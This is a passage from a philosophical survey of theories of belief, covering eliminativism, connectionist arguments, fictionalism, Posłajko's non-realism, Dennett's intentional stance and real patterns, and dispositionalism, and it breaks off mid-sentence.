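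There is also some doubt about what the theory is. Stich and Ravenscroft (1994), in *What is folk psychology?*, point out that "folk psychology" can mean either a body of information in people's heads that they use to predict one another or the theory implicit in their everyday talk about minds. Perhaps people have no such body of information and instead predict others by imagining themselves in the same position. Their success at prediction would then not support the theory implicit in their talk, and that theory's failures would not explain much about how they predict one another.

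### Sixteen sentences in one set of weights

Churchland argued mostly from the poor record of folk psychology. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argue that if certain connectionist models of human memory are right, then eliminativism is right too, because that kind of memory would leave no room for beliefs. They take no position on whether the models are right. A connectionist model is a network of simple units joined by connections of different strengths, called weights, and it learns by adjusting them.

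"Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology" claims that folk psychology is committed to propositional modularity, the view that beliefs are functionally discrete, have meanings, and cause behaviour and other beliefs. Functional discreteness is the controversial part. It makes sense to say that Henry woke from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys were in the refrigerator. It also makes sense to ask which of two beliefs led someone to a conclusion. Inspector Clouseau believes that the village hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train no longer runs. When the butler claims to have stayed at the hotel and come back on that train, Clouseau could infer from either belief that he is lying. According to common sense, Clouseau might have used only his belief about the hotel.

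Older models of memory allowed for this. In a semantic network, each proposition has its own node, with links to the concepts it involves, so a programmer can delete "the policeman arrested the hippie" and leave everything else as it was.

Ramsey and colleagues built a network with no such nodes. It had sixteen input units, four hidden units in the middle and one output unit. They coded sixteen simple sentences, some true (such as "Dogs have fur") and some false, as patterns of ones and zeros across the input units. A standard training procedure then adjusted the weights until the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. Each answer depends on many weights that also affect many other answers, so no part of the network is its memory that dogs have fur.

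They then trained a network on the same sixteen sentences plus "fish have eggs". In everyday terms, the second network knows one more thing than the first. But its weights differ throughout from the first network's, and no single part of it stores the extra item. The question about Clouseau has no answer either, because the network uses all its stored information in every response. Ramsey and colleagues add that indefinitely many networks could store "dogs have fur" without sharing any feature describable in terms of units and weights. If people were like this, those who believe that dogs have fur would not form a natural group for psychology.

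The comparison between the two networks is weaker evidence than it seems. Networks that start from different random weights usually end up with different weights even if they learn the same sentences, so the differences between these two don't isolate the effect of adding "fish have eggs". A better test would be whether someone could remove that sentence from the second network without changing its other answers. Shared weights don't rule this out, since a single change can be spread over every weight and still have a single effect.

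Many critics replied that discrete states might exist at another level of description. The sentence "dogs have fur" always produces the same pattern of values in the network's four hidden units, and that pattern causes the output, so perhaps the pattern is the belief. Ramsey and colleagues object that such patterns are brief, whereas Henry has beliefs about his keys even while he is asleep. A critic could reply that the belief is the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern. But all these dispositions depend on the same weights, which makes it hard to say that one of Clouseau's dispositions was active and another idle.

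This answer works against a realist like Fodor, who thinks beliefs are stored items that act separately, but it doesn't work against a dispositionalist, who never claimed that. It also doesn't rule out that the weights have some more abstract feature, not yet described, that corresponds to each sentence. The network therefore shows that a system can answer questions correctly without obvious discrete memories, but not that it has none.

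Even if no inner state matched what people say about beliefs, it would not follow that nobody believes anything. Copernicus thought Ptolemy was badly wrong about the planets but still accepted that there are planets. Physicists, however, concluded that there is no caloric, the fluid that was supposed to make things hot. Ramsey and colleagues admit that no general rule separates such cases, so one has to judge how different the old and new posits are. Stich later decided that the answer depends on how words refer. If "belief" refers to whatever fits most of what people say about beliefs, then it refers to nothing if they are badly wrong. If it refers to whatever people have been responding to all along when they use the word, then they can be wrong about nearly everything and still be talking about beliefs.

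Eliminativists should give up the argument from discreteness if investigators learn to add and remove beliefs one at a time in a human brain, with the expected effects on what the person says, does and infers. Churchland's broader argument would also be weaker if scientists who study the mind kept finding the concept of belief useful.

### Dropping belief from science alone

Jenson (2015), in *The Belief Illusion*, argues for a narrower eliminativism, in which cognitive scientists should stop using the category of belief but everyone else can keep using it. The argument starts from how scientists came to accept that molecules exist. Jean Perrin compared thirteen ways of estimating the number of molecules in a fixed quantity of a substance, based on phenomena as different as X-ray diffraction and the jiggling of particles in a liquid, and they all gave practically the same number. By contrast,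 Jenson calls a posit fragile if independent and supposedly reliable measures of it disagree widely and nobody can explain the disagreement away.

The measures of belief are what people say and what they do. In one study, people choosing among four identical pairs of stockings tended to take the pair on the far right, then explained their choice by its colour or texture. In another, people refused to wear a sweater supposedly owned by Hitler, even after hearing it had been washed, although some would presumably deny that a sweater can transmit evil. Jenson relies most on the implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort words and faces into paired categories. Most people who took the test on race said they had no racial preference, but were slower when "good" shared a key with African American faces.

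Jenson concludes that belief is fragile and suggests replacing it with more specific states, such as automatic and controlled representations. One might object that these are two kinds of belief, but on this view, calling them both beliefs does not help a psychologist explain the results. Jenson compares belief to the category of trees, which is useful to everybody but corresponds to no biological group, so botanists sort plants in other ways.

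The evidence is weaker than the comparison with Perrin suggests. Someone who believes that the right-hand stockings are softer will naturally take them, so their words and actions agree. On the race tests, both measures showed an average preference for white people, of 0.80 standard deviations on the implicit measure and 0.31 on people's own reports. Jenson also chose studies in which words and behaviour conflict, whereas a fair test would include mundane subjects such as whether a bridge is closed. If people's statements, choices, bets and surprise usually agreed about such things, belief would be robust in most cases, though fragile in marginal ones.

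### Does eliminativism refute itself?

The usual objection to the stronger view, on which nobody believes anything, is that no one can coherently hold it. Lynne Rudder Baker made this objection in *Saving Belief* (1987), under the heading of cognitive suicide. Eliminativists assert that there are no beliefs and give reasons for thinking so, but sincerely asserting something expresses a belief, and giving reasons invites others to believe. If the thesis is true, nobody has ever asserted it or had a reason to accept it.

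Churchland had already answered an earlier form of this charge with a parody. A vitalist, who thinks a special spirit makes things alive, might argue that anyone who denies this refutes himself, because without a vital spirit he would be dead and his noises would mean nothing. The vitalist's mistake is to assume his own theory of what it takes to be alive. Likewise, Baker's argument assumes that assertion requires belief, while an eliminativist expects a better theory to explain assertion in some other way.

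The parody shows that the charge of self-contradiction begs the question. But biologists went on to explain life without vital spirit, while eliminativists have little to offer in place of belief to explain asserting, being mistaken or having a reason. Baker's objection is best read as a demand for such an explanation. Until someone provides one, eliminativism is incomplete, which is a less serious fault than self-contradiction.

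Paul Boghossian's 1990 version concerns meaning. Some eliminativists deny that there are beliefs because they think nothing in the physical world could make a brain state be about anything. The same reasoning seems to apply to written and spoken sentences. If it does, the sentence "there are no beliefs" isn't about anything either, and can't be true. This is a serious problem for anyone who rejects beliefs on those grounds, but it hardly affects the argument of Ramsey and colleagues, which concerns whether stored information comes in separate pieces and gives no reason to doubt that sentences have meanings.

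### The mind as a metaphor

Fictionalists can avoid much of this trouble because they do not want people to stop talking about beliefs. Adam Toon's *Mind as Metaphor* (2023) describes such talk as a metaphor drawn from public objects like notes, pictures and spoken sentences. When we say that Ann believes the bridge is closed, we speak as if she carried an inner note reading "bridge closed" and consulted it when planning a journey. She has no such note, but she usually does what someone with one would do, such as taking the detour and warning colleagues, so the metaphor conveys something true about her.

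Toon draws on Kendall Walton's account of make-believe. Someone who says that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot pretends that Italy is a boot as a quick way to say where the town is. In the same way, a speaker who mentions Ann's belief uses a pretence to convey information about her conduct. Stating that information literally would be impractical, since there is no end to the things she might do or say because of the closure, and they all depend on what else is going on. The metaphor fits fairly well even with her lapse on the way to work, when she was like someone who had forgotten to read a note in her pocket.

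Tamás Demeter's version of fictionalism puts more weight on what people are trying to do when they ascribe beliefs. Mölder likewise describes fictionalism as a view about talk of minds, not about mental entities. On this view, ascriptions can be true or false, but people don't make them in order to represent facts about minds. If that is right, it is no criticism of the practice that there are no inner causes for it to represent.

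The obvious objection to fictionalism is that it presupposes the kind of mental state it treats as fictional. Pretending and imagining themselves look like propositional attitudes, so people who merely pretend that there are beliefs would still seem to have such an attitude. If their pretending is also part of the fiction, they must be pretending to pretend, and so on without end.

Toon can answer that his view rules out inner representations but not pretending. A child who holds a banana to her ear and chats to it is pretending to use a telephone, and we can see this from what she does. Ryle, who also rejected inner representations, gave a similar account of pretending.

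This stops the regress but creates another difficulty. If the right pattern of behaviour is enough for a child literally to pretend, it is hard to see why it isn't enough for Ann literally to believe. Belief talk would then not be a fiction, and Toon's view would become dispositionalism. To avoid this, Toon needs the meaning of "believe" to include a picture of an inner item that the meaning of "pretend" lacks. That claim about what ordinary speakers mean needs evidence from ordinary speakers.

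Such evidence could come from comparing belief talk with admitted metaphors. People who say that a colleague exploded will readily take it back if asked whether he really did. If they refuse to take back "she believes the bridge is closed", and can't say what it might be a metaphor for, it is at best a dead metaphor, and dead metaphors tend to become literal descriptions. Fictionalism would fail in a different way if something like Stich's screen turned up inside people's heads and played the causal role, because the note would be real.

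### Existing without being real

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit gave what may be the simplest reply to eliminativism. As common-sense functionalists, they think that people have beliefs if the everyday platitudes about belief are true of them, and anyone can see that they are. Once Ann has remembered the closure, turned the car round and telephoned her colleagues, she believes the bridge is closed. It would be strange to deny this because of a discovery about neurons, since the evidence that she believes it is much better than the evidence for any philosophical theory.

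Churchland had anticipated a defence of this sort. Alchemists held that a spirit they called mercury made metals shiny and able to melt. When modern chemistry arrived, an alchemist could have redefined being "ensouled by mercury" as the functional state of tending to shine, melt when heated and combine with certain other things. Many things meet those conditions, so the alchemist could have kept the theory. Churchland objects that the same trick would protect any theory, however bad.

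But the redefined claim would be true, since there are shiny things that melt. The alchemist still has no good reason to group them together, because chemists can group substances by their atoms and learn far more. One can therefore agree with Jackson and Pettit that beliefs exist and still suspect that they make a poor category, which is Posłajko's view in *Defending Minimal Non-Realism*.

Posłajko follows the philosopher Amie Thomasson in treating questions about existence as easy to answer. To find out whether tables exist, one works out when people apply the word "table" and then looks around the room. By this method, beliefs certainly exist. Posłajko treats whether they are real as a further question, and answers it using David Lewis's distinction between natural and non-natural properties.

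For Lewis, a property is a set of possible things. The property of being a donkey is the set of all donkeys, including those that might have existed but don't. Any set counts, so there is also a property shared only by Napoleon and a particular teacup. A small minority of properties are natural, meaning that things that have them objectively resemble each other and share causal powers. Naturalness comes in degrees. The properties in fundamental physics are the most natural, and being money is fairly natural. Posłajko counts a property as real if it is reasonably natural, and gives three reasons for denying that belief is.

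He denies that people who share a belief are objectively similar. A scholar of American politics and a student who once skimmed a textbook may both believe that Kennedy went to Harvard, but differ in most of what they remember, say or do about it. This draws on a case from Stich (1983), in *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*. Mrs. T was shocked as a young woman by the assassination of President McKinley in 1901, and in old age gradually lost her memory. Weeks before her death she could still say that McKinley was assassinated, but she didn't know whether he was alive, what an assassination was or what dying was. Nearly everyone Stich asked said she no longer believed that McKinley was assassinated. So whether someone has a belief depends on how much else they believe, and there is no definite amount that counts as enough in common sense.

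He also denies that beliefs cause behaviour. One worry is that if the physical state of Ann's brain is enough to make her turn the wheel, its being a belief about a bridge seems to add nothing. Another is that the real cause may not match any one of the beliefs we might ascribe, as with Cynthia and her beer. The first worry proves too much, since the same reasoning would imply that a rise in interest rates causes nothing. Mölder, who agrees with Posłajko on most points, suggests a compromise. On this view, beliefs have no causal power of their own, but an explanation that mentions them can still be causally relevant because it indicates that some process in the brain is producing the behaviour.

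Finally, he doubts that anyone will explain in naturalistic terms how beliefs have content. One might say that a brain state is about whatever evolution selected it to detect, but this doesn't settle what a frog's brain state is about. The frog's brain responds to small dark moving things, which in a pond are mostly flies, and selection would have favoured the response whether we describe it as detecting flies, food or dark specks. Human beliefs have much more specific content. This is a real difficulty, but the lack of a solution is weak evidence that content is unreal.

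### Is the definition arbitrary?

Several contributors to the symposium on Posłajko's book complained that he had defined realism in a way that favoured his own position. Bantegnie thought the definition made dispositionalists anti-realists from the start. Horowitz thought it excluded anything defined by its function. Hensel had the opposite worry, that realists could escape any refutation. If there turned out to be no language of thought, they could say that beliefs are still a natural kind and that we had been wrong about what they are like.

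Posłajko replies to Horowitz by comparing two functional categories, valves and predators. We can learn almost nothing about valves in general beyond their definition. Predators, however, seem to share many features besides hunting other animals, so the category supports surprising generalisations. Posłajko thinks that people who believe a given proposition are more like valves, but he accepts that evidence could show otherwise. He replies to Hensel that philosophers care about beliefs as states that both have propositional content and cause behaviour, so if nothing does both, realists will have lost the argument even if they use the word "belief" for something else.

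These replies mostly succeed, because they turn a dispute about a label into an answerable question. But to make them, Posłajko now concedes to Bantegnie that dispositionalism is realist if each belief's dispositions share an underlying basis, and somewhere between realism and non-realism if only rough laws connect them. How far his view differs from dispositionalism therefore depends on how closely connected actual people's dispositions are.

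In *Locating Belief on the Spectrum of Existence*, Zawidzki complains that Posłajko never says where beliefs belong between arbitrary sets and money. Money is hard to explain in physical terms too, since what counts as a dollar depends on what people believe and want, yet economists make good predictions about it. Detectives also make good predictions about beliefs when they trick a suspect into giving himself away. Zawidzki suggests that believing something might be a social role. If I say that Cleveland is north of Columbus, others will hold me to the claim that Columbus is south of Cleveland, and will complain if I drive the wrong way. That pressure makes people who say the same thing behave alike, which would make belief a natural kind that society maintains.

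Curry, in *Beliefs Are Real(ly for Social Animals)*, reaches a similar conclusion by looking at the people who ascribe beliefs. For example, Alicja thinks her friends Jan and Lena expect Poland to qualify for the World Cup, and uses this to predict how they will bet. Curry compares beliefs with poisons, which share no chemical property but have similar effects on living things. Beliefs may likewise be alike in how they fit the models other people use.

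Posłajko objected that facts about the people who ascribe beliefs don't show that believers have anything important in common, just as facts about people who classify others by race don't show that races are natural kinds. Curry grants that a practice can have effects even if the things it is supposed to be about don't exist. For example, accusations of witchcraft led to burnings although there were no witches. But the accusers were always wrong, whereas Alicja is often right, and she wins her bets only when she is right. So the explanation of her success has to mention Jan and Lena's beliefs as well as what she thinks they believe.

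Posłajko replies that an ascription can be true without supporting predictions. Many people are heads of state, and diplomats need the category, but some heads of state are dictators and others have only ceremonial duties, so there is little to discover about them as a group. He thinks the role of a believer supports just as few predictions. In an example he takes from Wright, someone who believes that the sea is cold may refuse to bathe, or may plunge in to show British fortitude, because almost any behaviour fits the belief given suitable desires.

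This last argument is not very strong. Mass is about as natural as a property can be, yet we can't predict how a ball will move from its mass without knowing the forces on it. The important question is whether there are stable laws for combining beliefs with desires. Folk psychology has rough ones, full of exceptions for confusion, weakness of will and competing desires, and it is fair to ask whether anyone can improve on them. Curry's example also has a gap, because Alicja knows Jan and Lena well, and her success may owe more to what she knows about these two people than to anything believers in general share.

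Posłajko argues from the lack of positive evidence. He says the question is open, and that non-realism should be the default until someone finds surprising generalisations about belief. A lack of evidence normally supports suspending judgement, and it supports denial only if people have searched where the evidence ought to be. Psychologists have searched for some time, and the failure to replicate the effect of free choice in dissonance experiments removes one of the better candidates for such a generalisation. Another candidate remains, Porot and Mandelbaum's claim that people automatically believe what they understand. If it held for beliefs on every sort of subject, it would be the kind of generalisation Posłajko says is missing.

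An experiment could test the social version directly. Observers would predict what strangers will do in new situations. All of them would get the same full description of the strangers' desires and past behaviour, but only some would also be told what the strangers believe. If those observers predicted no better than the rest, the belief ascriptions would only have summarised what the others already knew, as Posłajko expects. If they predicted much better, and across many kinds of belief, he would have to treat belief as much more like money.

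## Beliefs as patterns: interpretivism and dispositionalism

Daniel Dennett thinks that everyone constantly predicts what other people will do from what they believe and want. He thinks this works so well that we could have no dealings with one another without it, and he takes its success as the main reason to think that beliefs are real. He concludes that talk of beliefs describes a pattern in people's conduct, not that there are sentences in the head.

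There is a good case for looking for beliefs in patterns of action, feeling and reasoning. Ann takes the detour, tells her colleagues to do the same, groans when someone mentions the bridge and works out that she must leave home earlier. Her colleagues have never seen her brain, but on this evidence they say that she believes the bridge is closed. If they knew that she would go on acting, feeling and reasoning like this in every situation where the bridge mattered, it is hard to think what else they would need to know to say that she believed it, or what they could mean by adding that perhaps she didn't.

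A representationalist will answer that Ann's conduct is only evidence of her belief, as a fever is evidence of a virus. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) contrasts this view with another, on which asking whether someone has a belief is like asking whether she has style or talent, and the answer depends partly on the questioner's interests. He wants to keep part of each view. He holds that whether Ann believes the bridge is closed is an objective matter, but that only someone who uses a particular strategy to predict what she does can detect the belief, and only the strategy's success can confirm it.

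### Three ways of predicting

Dennett calls the strategy the intentional stance and compares it with two others. From the physical stance, one predicts what a thing will do from its material and the laws of physics, as a cook does in predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. From the design stance, one ignores the material and assumes that the thing will do what it is designed to do. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. But to predict what the clock will do when pumped full of liquid helium, one needs the physical stance.

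To take the intentional stance toward something, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act on its beliefs to get what it wants. Dennett's first rule is to ascribe to the agent all the truths that bear on its interests and that its experience has made available. Ann has read the email, for example, so we ascribe to her the belief that the bridge is closed. If we follow this rule, we ascribe too many beliefs, since people forget things. We also leave out false beliefs, which need a special explanation that usually rests on true ones. For example, a man wrongly believes that there is a snake on the barstool because he rightly believes that he seems to see one. Dennett also starts by assuming that the agent draws every conclusion that follows from its beliefs, then lowers this standard as needed.

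This strategy gives the wrong prediction about Ann's route on the morning after the email. Physics would in principle give the right one, but nobody could do the calculation. A predictor who moves from physics to design, and from design to beliefs, gives up some accuracy but saves an enormous amount of work. To predict that a man will duck when a brick flies at his head, we only need to suppose that he sees it and doesn't want it to hit him.

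On Dennett's version of interpretivism, anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and voluminously is a believer in the fullest sense.

### What makes a pattern real

Fictionalists think that talk of belief can be useful without describing anything real. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, replies with a test taken from the mathematics of information. A pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a complete list of the data, whether or not anyone has found that description.

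Suppose someone wants to send a sequence of 1,000 items, each of which is a 0 or a 1. Sending them one at a time takes 1,000 bits. But suppose the sequence follows a simple rule, ten 1s and then ten 0s and so on, except that a fraction *e* of the items break it. The sender can then state the rule and say which items are the exceptions. Picking out the right set of exceptions from all the possible sets of that size takes about 1,000 × H(*e*) bits, where H is the binary entropy:

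H(*e*) = −*e* log₂ *e* − (1 − *e*) log₂ (1 − *e*)

| Items that break the rule | Bits to list the exceptions | Bits saved, before counting the rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 81 | 919 |
| 10% | 469 | 531 |
| 25% | 811 | 189 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 0 |

Stating the rule also takes some bits. If it takes 40, the rule stops saving bits when about 38% of the items break it. Up to that point there is a real pattern, even though someone who relied on it would often be wrong. At 50% there is no pattern left to find, and Dennett thinks it makes little sense to say that the pattern is still there but nobody could discern it.

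Dennett argues that a pattern of this sort does not disappear once we know what is going on underneath. His example is the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway. It has a grid of cells that are either on or off, and a single rule fixes what each cell does next from the state of its eight neighbours. Nothing is hidden, so anyone with enough patience can predict the whole grid perfectly. Some five-cell shapes, called gliders, travel across the grid, and someone could in principle build a chess-playing computer out of such shapes, using about ten trillion cells. A person who recognised the computer could predict what those cells would do, with a small risk of error, by working out White's best move. Someone who knew only the rule for the cells could also predict everything, with vastly more calculation, but would not recognise that the computer was playing chess.

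Fodor could accept all this and still ask what produces the pattern in human conduct. He thinks a clean process in the brain produces it, and slips and distractions then blur it, much as a printer might print neat black bars and then scatter stray dots over them. Dennett points out that neat bars can also form in the opposite way, starting from dots that merely cluster around certain places. If small groups of neighbouring dots repeatedly take the colour of their majority, new edges appear.

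Dennett suggests that language sharpens beliefs in a similar way. He imagines a customer who asks for baked beans and hears the reply "How many?" People constantly have to state what they think and want more exactly than they had it in mind. If so, the neat sentences people use to state their beliefs are poor evidence for neat sentences in the brain. The experiments on stored representations bear on which explanation is right, but the pattern is real under either one.

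### Two interpretations of one person

Dennett's interpreter already knows a great deal about people. Davidson asked what an interpreter could work out with much less. His radical interpreter doesn't know the language of the people she is interpreting, but she can observe, for example, that a man says "Es regnet" when it is raining. Davidson also lets her know which sentences the man holds true. But whether he holds a sentence true depends on both what it means and what he believes. He may mean that it is raining and believe that it is, or he may mean that the sun is shining and wrongly believe that it is.

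To make progress she has to assume that he is mostly right about such things, an assumption philosophers call the principle of charity. Davidson holds that no one can be interpreted without it, because if her interpretation made the man's words mostly false or incoherent, she would have no reason to think she had found out what they meant. Under a rival principle, humanity, she should make the man as intelligible as possible, even if that means making him wrong. Humanity gives the better result for Ann on the afternoon before she opened the email. The bridge's closure was already certain, but she had no way of knowing that, so it makes more sense to ascribe a false belief to her than a true one.

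Even with charity, two interpreters may reach different accounts of what a person believes. Davidson thought this no more worrying than having two scales for temperature. If one person says that it is 32 degrees Fahrenheit and another says that it is 0 degrees Celsius, they agree about the weather. Dennett thinks the comparison makes indeterminacy look too harmless, because rival interpreters could make different predictions.

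Suppose Jones and Brown have different rules for the sequence of 1,000 items, and each rule fails on 100 items, but never on the same one. Each needs about 469 bits to list his exceptions, so if the rules are equally long, the full descriptions are too. Jones and Brown disagree on 200 items, and each is right on 100 of them. If there is no pattern in which of them is right, neither can use his errors to improve his rule. Both would also make money betting on the sequence if they allowed for a 10% error rate when setting their odds.

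Their rules need not be equally accurate. A rule that fails on 1% of the items needs 388 fewer bits to specify its exceptions than a rule that fails on 10%. If the more accurate rule takes 388 more bits to state, the two descriptions are the same length. The choice between the simple rule and the accurate one then depends on how serious mistakes would be and how much work one is willing to do.

Dennett applies this to a woman called Ella, whom Jones and Brown both interpret. They agree about most of what she believes and wants, but Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones does not. Dennett denies that her suicide would show that Brown understood her better. Jones can count his failure as noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order the steak or the lobster. In the last moments before Ella acts, the evidence will favour Brown, but it comes from details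 that both men had agreed to ignore to keep their accounts manageable. If their long-run records are equally good, Dennett thinks that no deeper fact makes one of them right about what she really believed.

In such cases, combining the two rules may give a better description of the data, but it doesn't help us choose between them. Where Jones's and Brown's rules for the sequence agree, both are correct, and one further bit settles each of the 200 disputed items. That takes 200 bits instead of 469, so the combined description is shorter if the second rule takes fewer than 269 bits to state. Applied to Ella, this approach would give us two accounts of her mind and a record of which did better on each occasion, not a third account of what she believes.

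The more serious limitation is that Dennett has only described a possibility, which he says depends on Fodor being wrong about what produces the pattern. So interpretivists can't use Ella as an argument against Fodor, though they can use her to explain what they would expect if he is wrong.

### The dispositional stereotype

Dennett looks mainly at what a person does. *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (Schwitzgebel, 2000) revives Ryle's approach but also includes what the person feels and infers. On Schwitzgebel's account, each belief has a dispositional stereotype, a cluster of dispositions that people associate with having the belief. To have the belief is to match this stereotype closely enough and in the right respects.

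His example in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”* is the belief that plaid dungarees are hideous. Some dispositions in its stereotype are behavioural, such as saying so if asked and refusing to wear them. Others are phenomenal, meaning they concern conscious experience, such as feeling revolted at the sight of a pair. The rest are cognitive, such as thinking less of a friend's taste on seeing her in them. All of them hold only if other things are equal. A tactful person, for instance, will keep quiet when the friend is proud of her purchase. Nobody could list all the dispositions, but competent speakers can extend the list. For example, they can add that someone who finds plaid dungarees hideous might wear them to get rid of a suitor.

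Schwitzgebel compares beliefs with personality traits. Being an extravert consists in being disposed to act, feel and think as extraverts do. Something in an extravert's brain explains why she seeks out company, but if two equally outgoing people turned out to have quite different brains, nobody would conclude that one of them was not really an extravert.

Schwitzgebel supports the comparison with an argument about why people want to know what others believe. You care whether your friend finds plaid dungarees hideous because you want to know what to buy for her birthday and what she is silently thinking about your boyfriend's clothes. Suppose your friends Trina and Jordan share all the relevant dispositions but their minds work differently underneath, and a philosopher says that only Trina "believes", while Jordan merely "schmelieves". You would soon want a word for what they have in common.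 You would use it far more often than the other two, and it would be the only one you could apply to a new acquaintance whose inner workings you didn't know. He thinks "believe" already is that word, or ought to be.

This is a good argument about which concept is useful in everyday life, but less persuasive about science. A psychologist who wants to know why Trina forgets things that Jordan remembers would need to distinguish between them. Schwitzgebel answers that psychologists are free to study the architecture of human minds, but that a general account of belief shouldn't be tied to the details of one species. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum could reply that most sciences start with the cases they have.

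### Who decides which dispositions count

A dispositionalist needs to explain which of a person's dispositions belong to a given belief, and why. Ann is disposed to blow on her hot coffee, and she may also be disposed to sneeze if she puts it down next to a vase of daisies, but only the first disposition seems to belong to her belief that the coffee is hot. Curry (2021), in *How Beliefs are like Colors*, pursues this question using an example of three people who all believe that a mug contains hot coffee. Mo, the barista, is proud of having served this roast at its best temperature. Delia, the customer, warns her small son, Roger. Roger is inclined to think that every cup in the café is full of something scary and hot. Their dispositions differ so much that it isn't obvious what makes them all cases of one belief.

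Curry (2023), in *Why dispositionalism needs interpretivism*, sees only two plausible explanations of why the dispositions that make up a belief belong together. One is that they all come from a single inner state, but then it would be simpler to say that this state is the belief, and dispositionalism would become the view it opposes. The other is that they fit a model people use to interpret one another. Curry points out that Schwitzgebel's stereotypes are models of this kind, so Schwitzgebel is already an interpretivist without saying so.

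Curry accepts the surprising consequence that there could be no beliefs without interpreters. Curry compares beliefs to nutrients. A peach would have the same chemical ingredients if nothing could digest it, but it wouldn't be nutritious, because ingredients are nutrients only in relation to digestive systems. Likewise, people would have the same dispositions if nobody ever interpreted anyone, but nothing would group some of those dispositions together as beliefs.

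Posłajko thinks that dispositionalists should reject this addition, because a theory of how people ascribe beliefs doesn't establish what beliefs are. Someone could hold that we ascribe beliefs by comparing people with models and still think, with Fodor, that the models are rough guides to sentences in the head. A fictionalist could accept the same theory of ascription and deny that beliefs exist. Posłajko also doubts the comparison with food. The idea of being nutritious includes being able to nourish something, but hardly anyone thinks the idea of belief includes being ascribable by somebody. He prefers plain dispositionalism, with some cases left indeterminate, to an unexplained relation between believers and their interpreters.

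Curry is right that something has to select the relevant dispositions, and everyday practice is the obvious candidate, but it doesn't follow that the beliefs depend on the practice. Nothing about distances in general makes 42.195 kilometres special. People chose it as the length of a marathon, but roads of that length already existed. Similarly, our practice may explain why we have a word for Ann's pattern of dispositions and not for some other pattern, but she would have had that pattern without the practice. Curry could insist that it wouldn't then have been a belief, just as no road was a marathon course before people chose the distance. But once we agree that Ann would still have had the pattern, whether it would have counted as a belief seems to matter little.

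The disagreement matters more when interpreters use different models. In Curry's version of the Ella story, Jones and Brown know all her dispositions and predict her equally well. They attribute different beliefs to her only because, on Jones's theory, nobody ever believes that they ought to die. According to Curry, Ella then has one belief relative to Jones and another relative to Brown, much as a famous photograph of a dress looked white and gold to some people and blue and black to others. Posłajko would say that there is no fact about which belief she has. Another reasonable response is that Jones has a bad theory.

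Older versions of interpretivism have more trouble with the question of whose interpretation counts. If whatever an ordinary interpreter says is true, then nobody can be wrong about what someone else believes, which is absurd. Byrne's *Interpretivism* considers the alternative that your beliefs are whatever an ideal interpreter would say they are. Suppose you are walking alone in a forest. You notice a rabbit in the grass, give no sign of having seen it, and forget it before you get home. You briefly believed that there was a rabbit ahead, but an interpreter who had filmed you from every angle could not tell. Byrne also imagines someone with such sharp senses that he would notice any interpreter. He may believe, correctly, that nobody is interpreting him, but no interpreter could discover this belief, since he would give it up as soon as one arrived.

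The obvious repair for the rabbit case is to suppose that the interpreter also knows what you would have done. For example, if you had met someone hunting rabbits, you would have mentioned the one you saw. Byrne objects that no real interpreter has knowledge like that, so this interpreter is no longer an idealised version of us. Slors (2015), in *Interpretivism and the Meaning of Mental State Ascriptions*, in effect accepts this objection and drops the interpreter. On his view, to say that a man acted out of jealousy is to say that he was in a state that would have produced certain behaviour in certain circumstances. Whether that is true doesn't depend on what anyone thinks, and perhaps nobody will ever find out. Slors adds that this is the best answer to those who think interpretivism is really a form of fictionalism. If an ascription means only that the man would behave in certain ways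 in certain circumstances, it makes no further claim that the speaker could be pretending to believe.

This seems the best form of the view, and it removes most of the difference between interpretivism and dispositionalism. But it assumes that ordinary speakers mean nothing more than this when they ascribe beliefs, and that claim about usage needs evidence.

### Thermostats and cheap patterns

The intentional stance works on almost anything. Dennett applies it to clams, apple trees that are "cautious" about concluding that spring has come, and a thermostat that turns off the boiler once it believes the room is warm enough. If believing is just being predictable in this way, thermostats seem to have beliefs.

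In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Jonathan Bennett proposes a unity condition to exclude simple systems such as thermostats. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many sights and smells. No single mechanism covers all these episodes and nothing else, so we see what they have in common only when we say that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide it. With a thermostat, a single mechanism already covers every case. The same point can be put in terms of compression, since "It closes the switch below 65 degrees" is at least as short as any description that mentions the thermostat's beliefs, and predicts just as much. By that standard, the thermostat's behavior has a real pattern, but we don't need beliefs to describe it. There will be no sharp line between thermostats and animals, but this is a problem only if we assume there must be one.

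Requiring compression also keeps interpreters from counting any pattern they like as real. With enough ingenuity they can make any behaviour fit any belief, but the excuses they add make the description longer. Dennett gives the example of someone who insists that a woman didn't believe the gun was loaded, because she fantasised, for some further reason, that the bullets were chocolates wrapped in foil. After a few such additions it would be shorter to list what she did. A description is also unlikely to achieve much compression by luck. For any coding scheme fixed in advance, the chance that it will shorten a random sequence by *k* bits or more is at most 1 in 2ᵏ, so a saving of 20 bits would come about less than once in a million tries. The patterns astrologers find fail this test, and Dennett remarks that nobody has got rich by betting on them.

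For people, however, this is an analogy rather than a measurement, because nobody has an agreed way to encode a day of Ann's life as data, and the length of a description depends on the terms available for stating it. A short description of behaviour also doesn't show how the system works, since two chess programs could make the same moves by different methods. And a pattern can pass Dennett's test without forming a natural kind, so Posłajko could accept that beliefs are real patterns and still deny that they are real in his sense. Dennett calls his view a mild realism but says he doesn't much care about the label, so he and Posłajko may disagree less about beliefs than about how much one has to find before using the word "real".

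### Can a disposition cause anything?

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue that dispositionalists can't make sense of explanations such as "Ann turned round because she believed that the bridge was closed." A fragile glass breaks because something strikes it and because of its structure, not merely because it is fragile. If Ann's belief is a disposition, then presumably some underlying state caused her to turn round, and the dispositionalist has to say what kind of state it was. If it was a brain state, it probably differs from one believer to the next, which leaves unexplained why people who share a belief behave in similar ways. If it was a mental representation, the representationalist is right. A dispositionalist also can't simply deny that beliefs are causes, because Schwitzgebel's stereotypes include dispositions to draw inferences, and an inference is a process in which some beliefs cause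 others.

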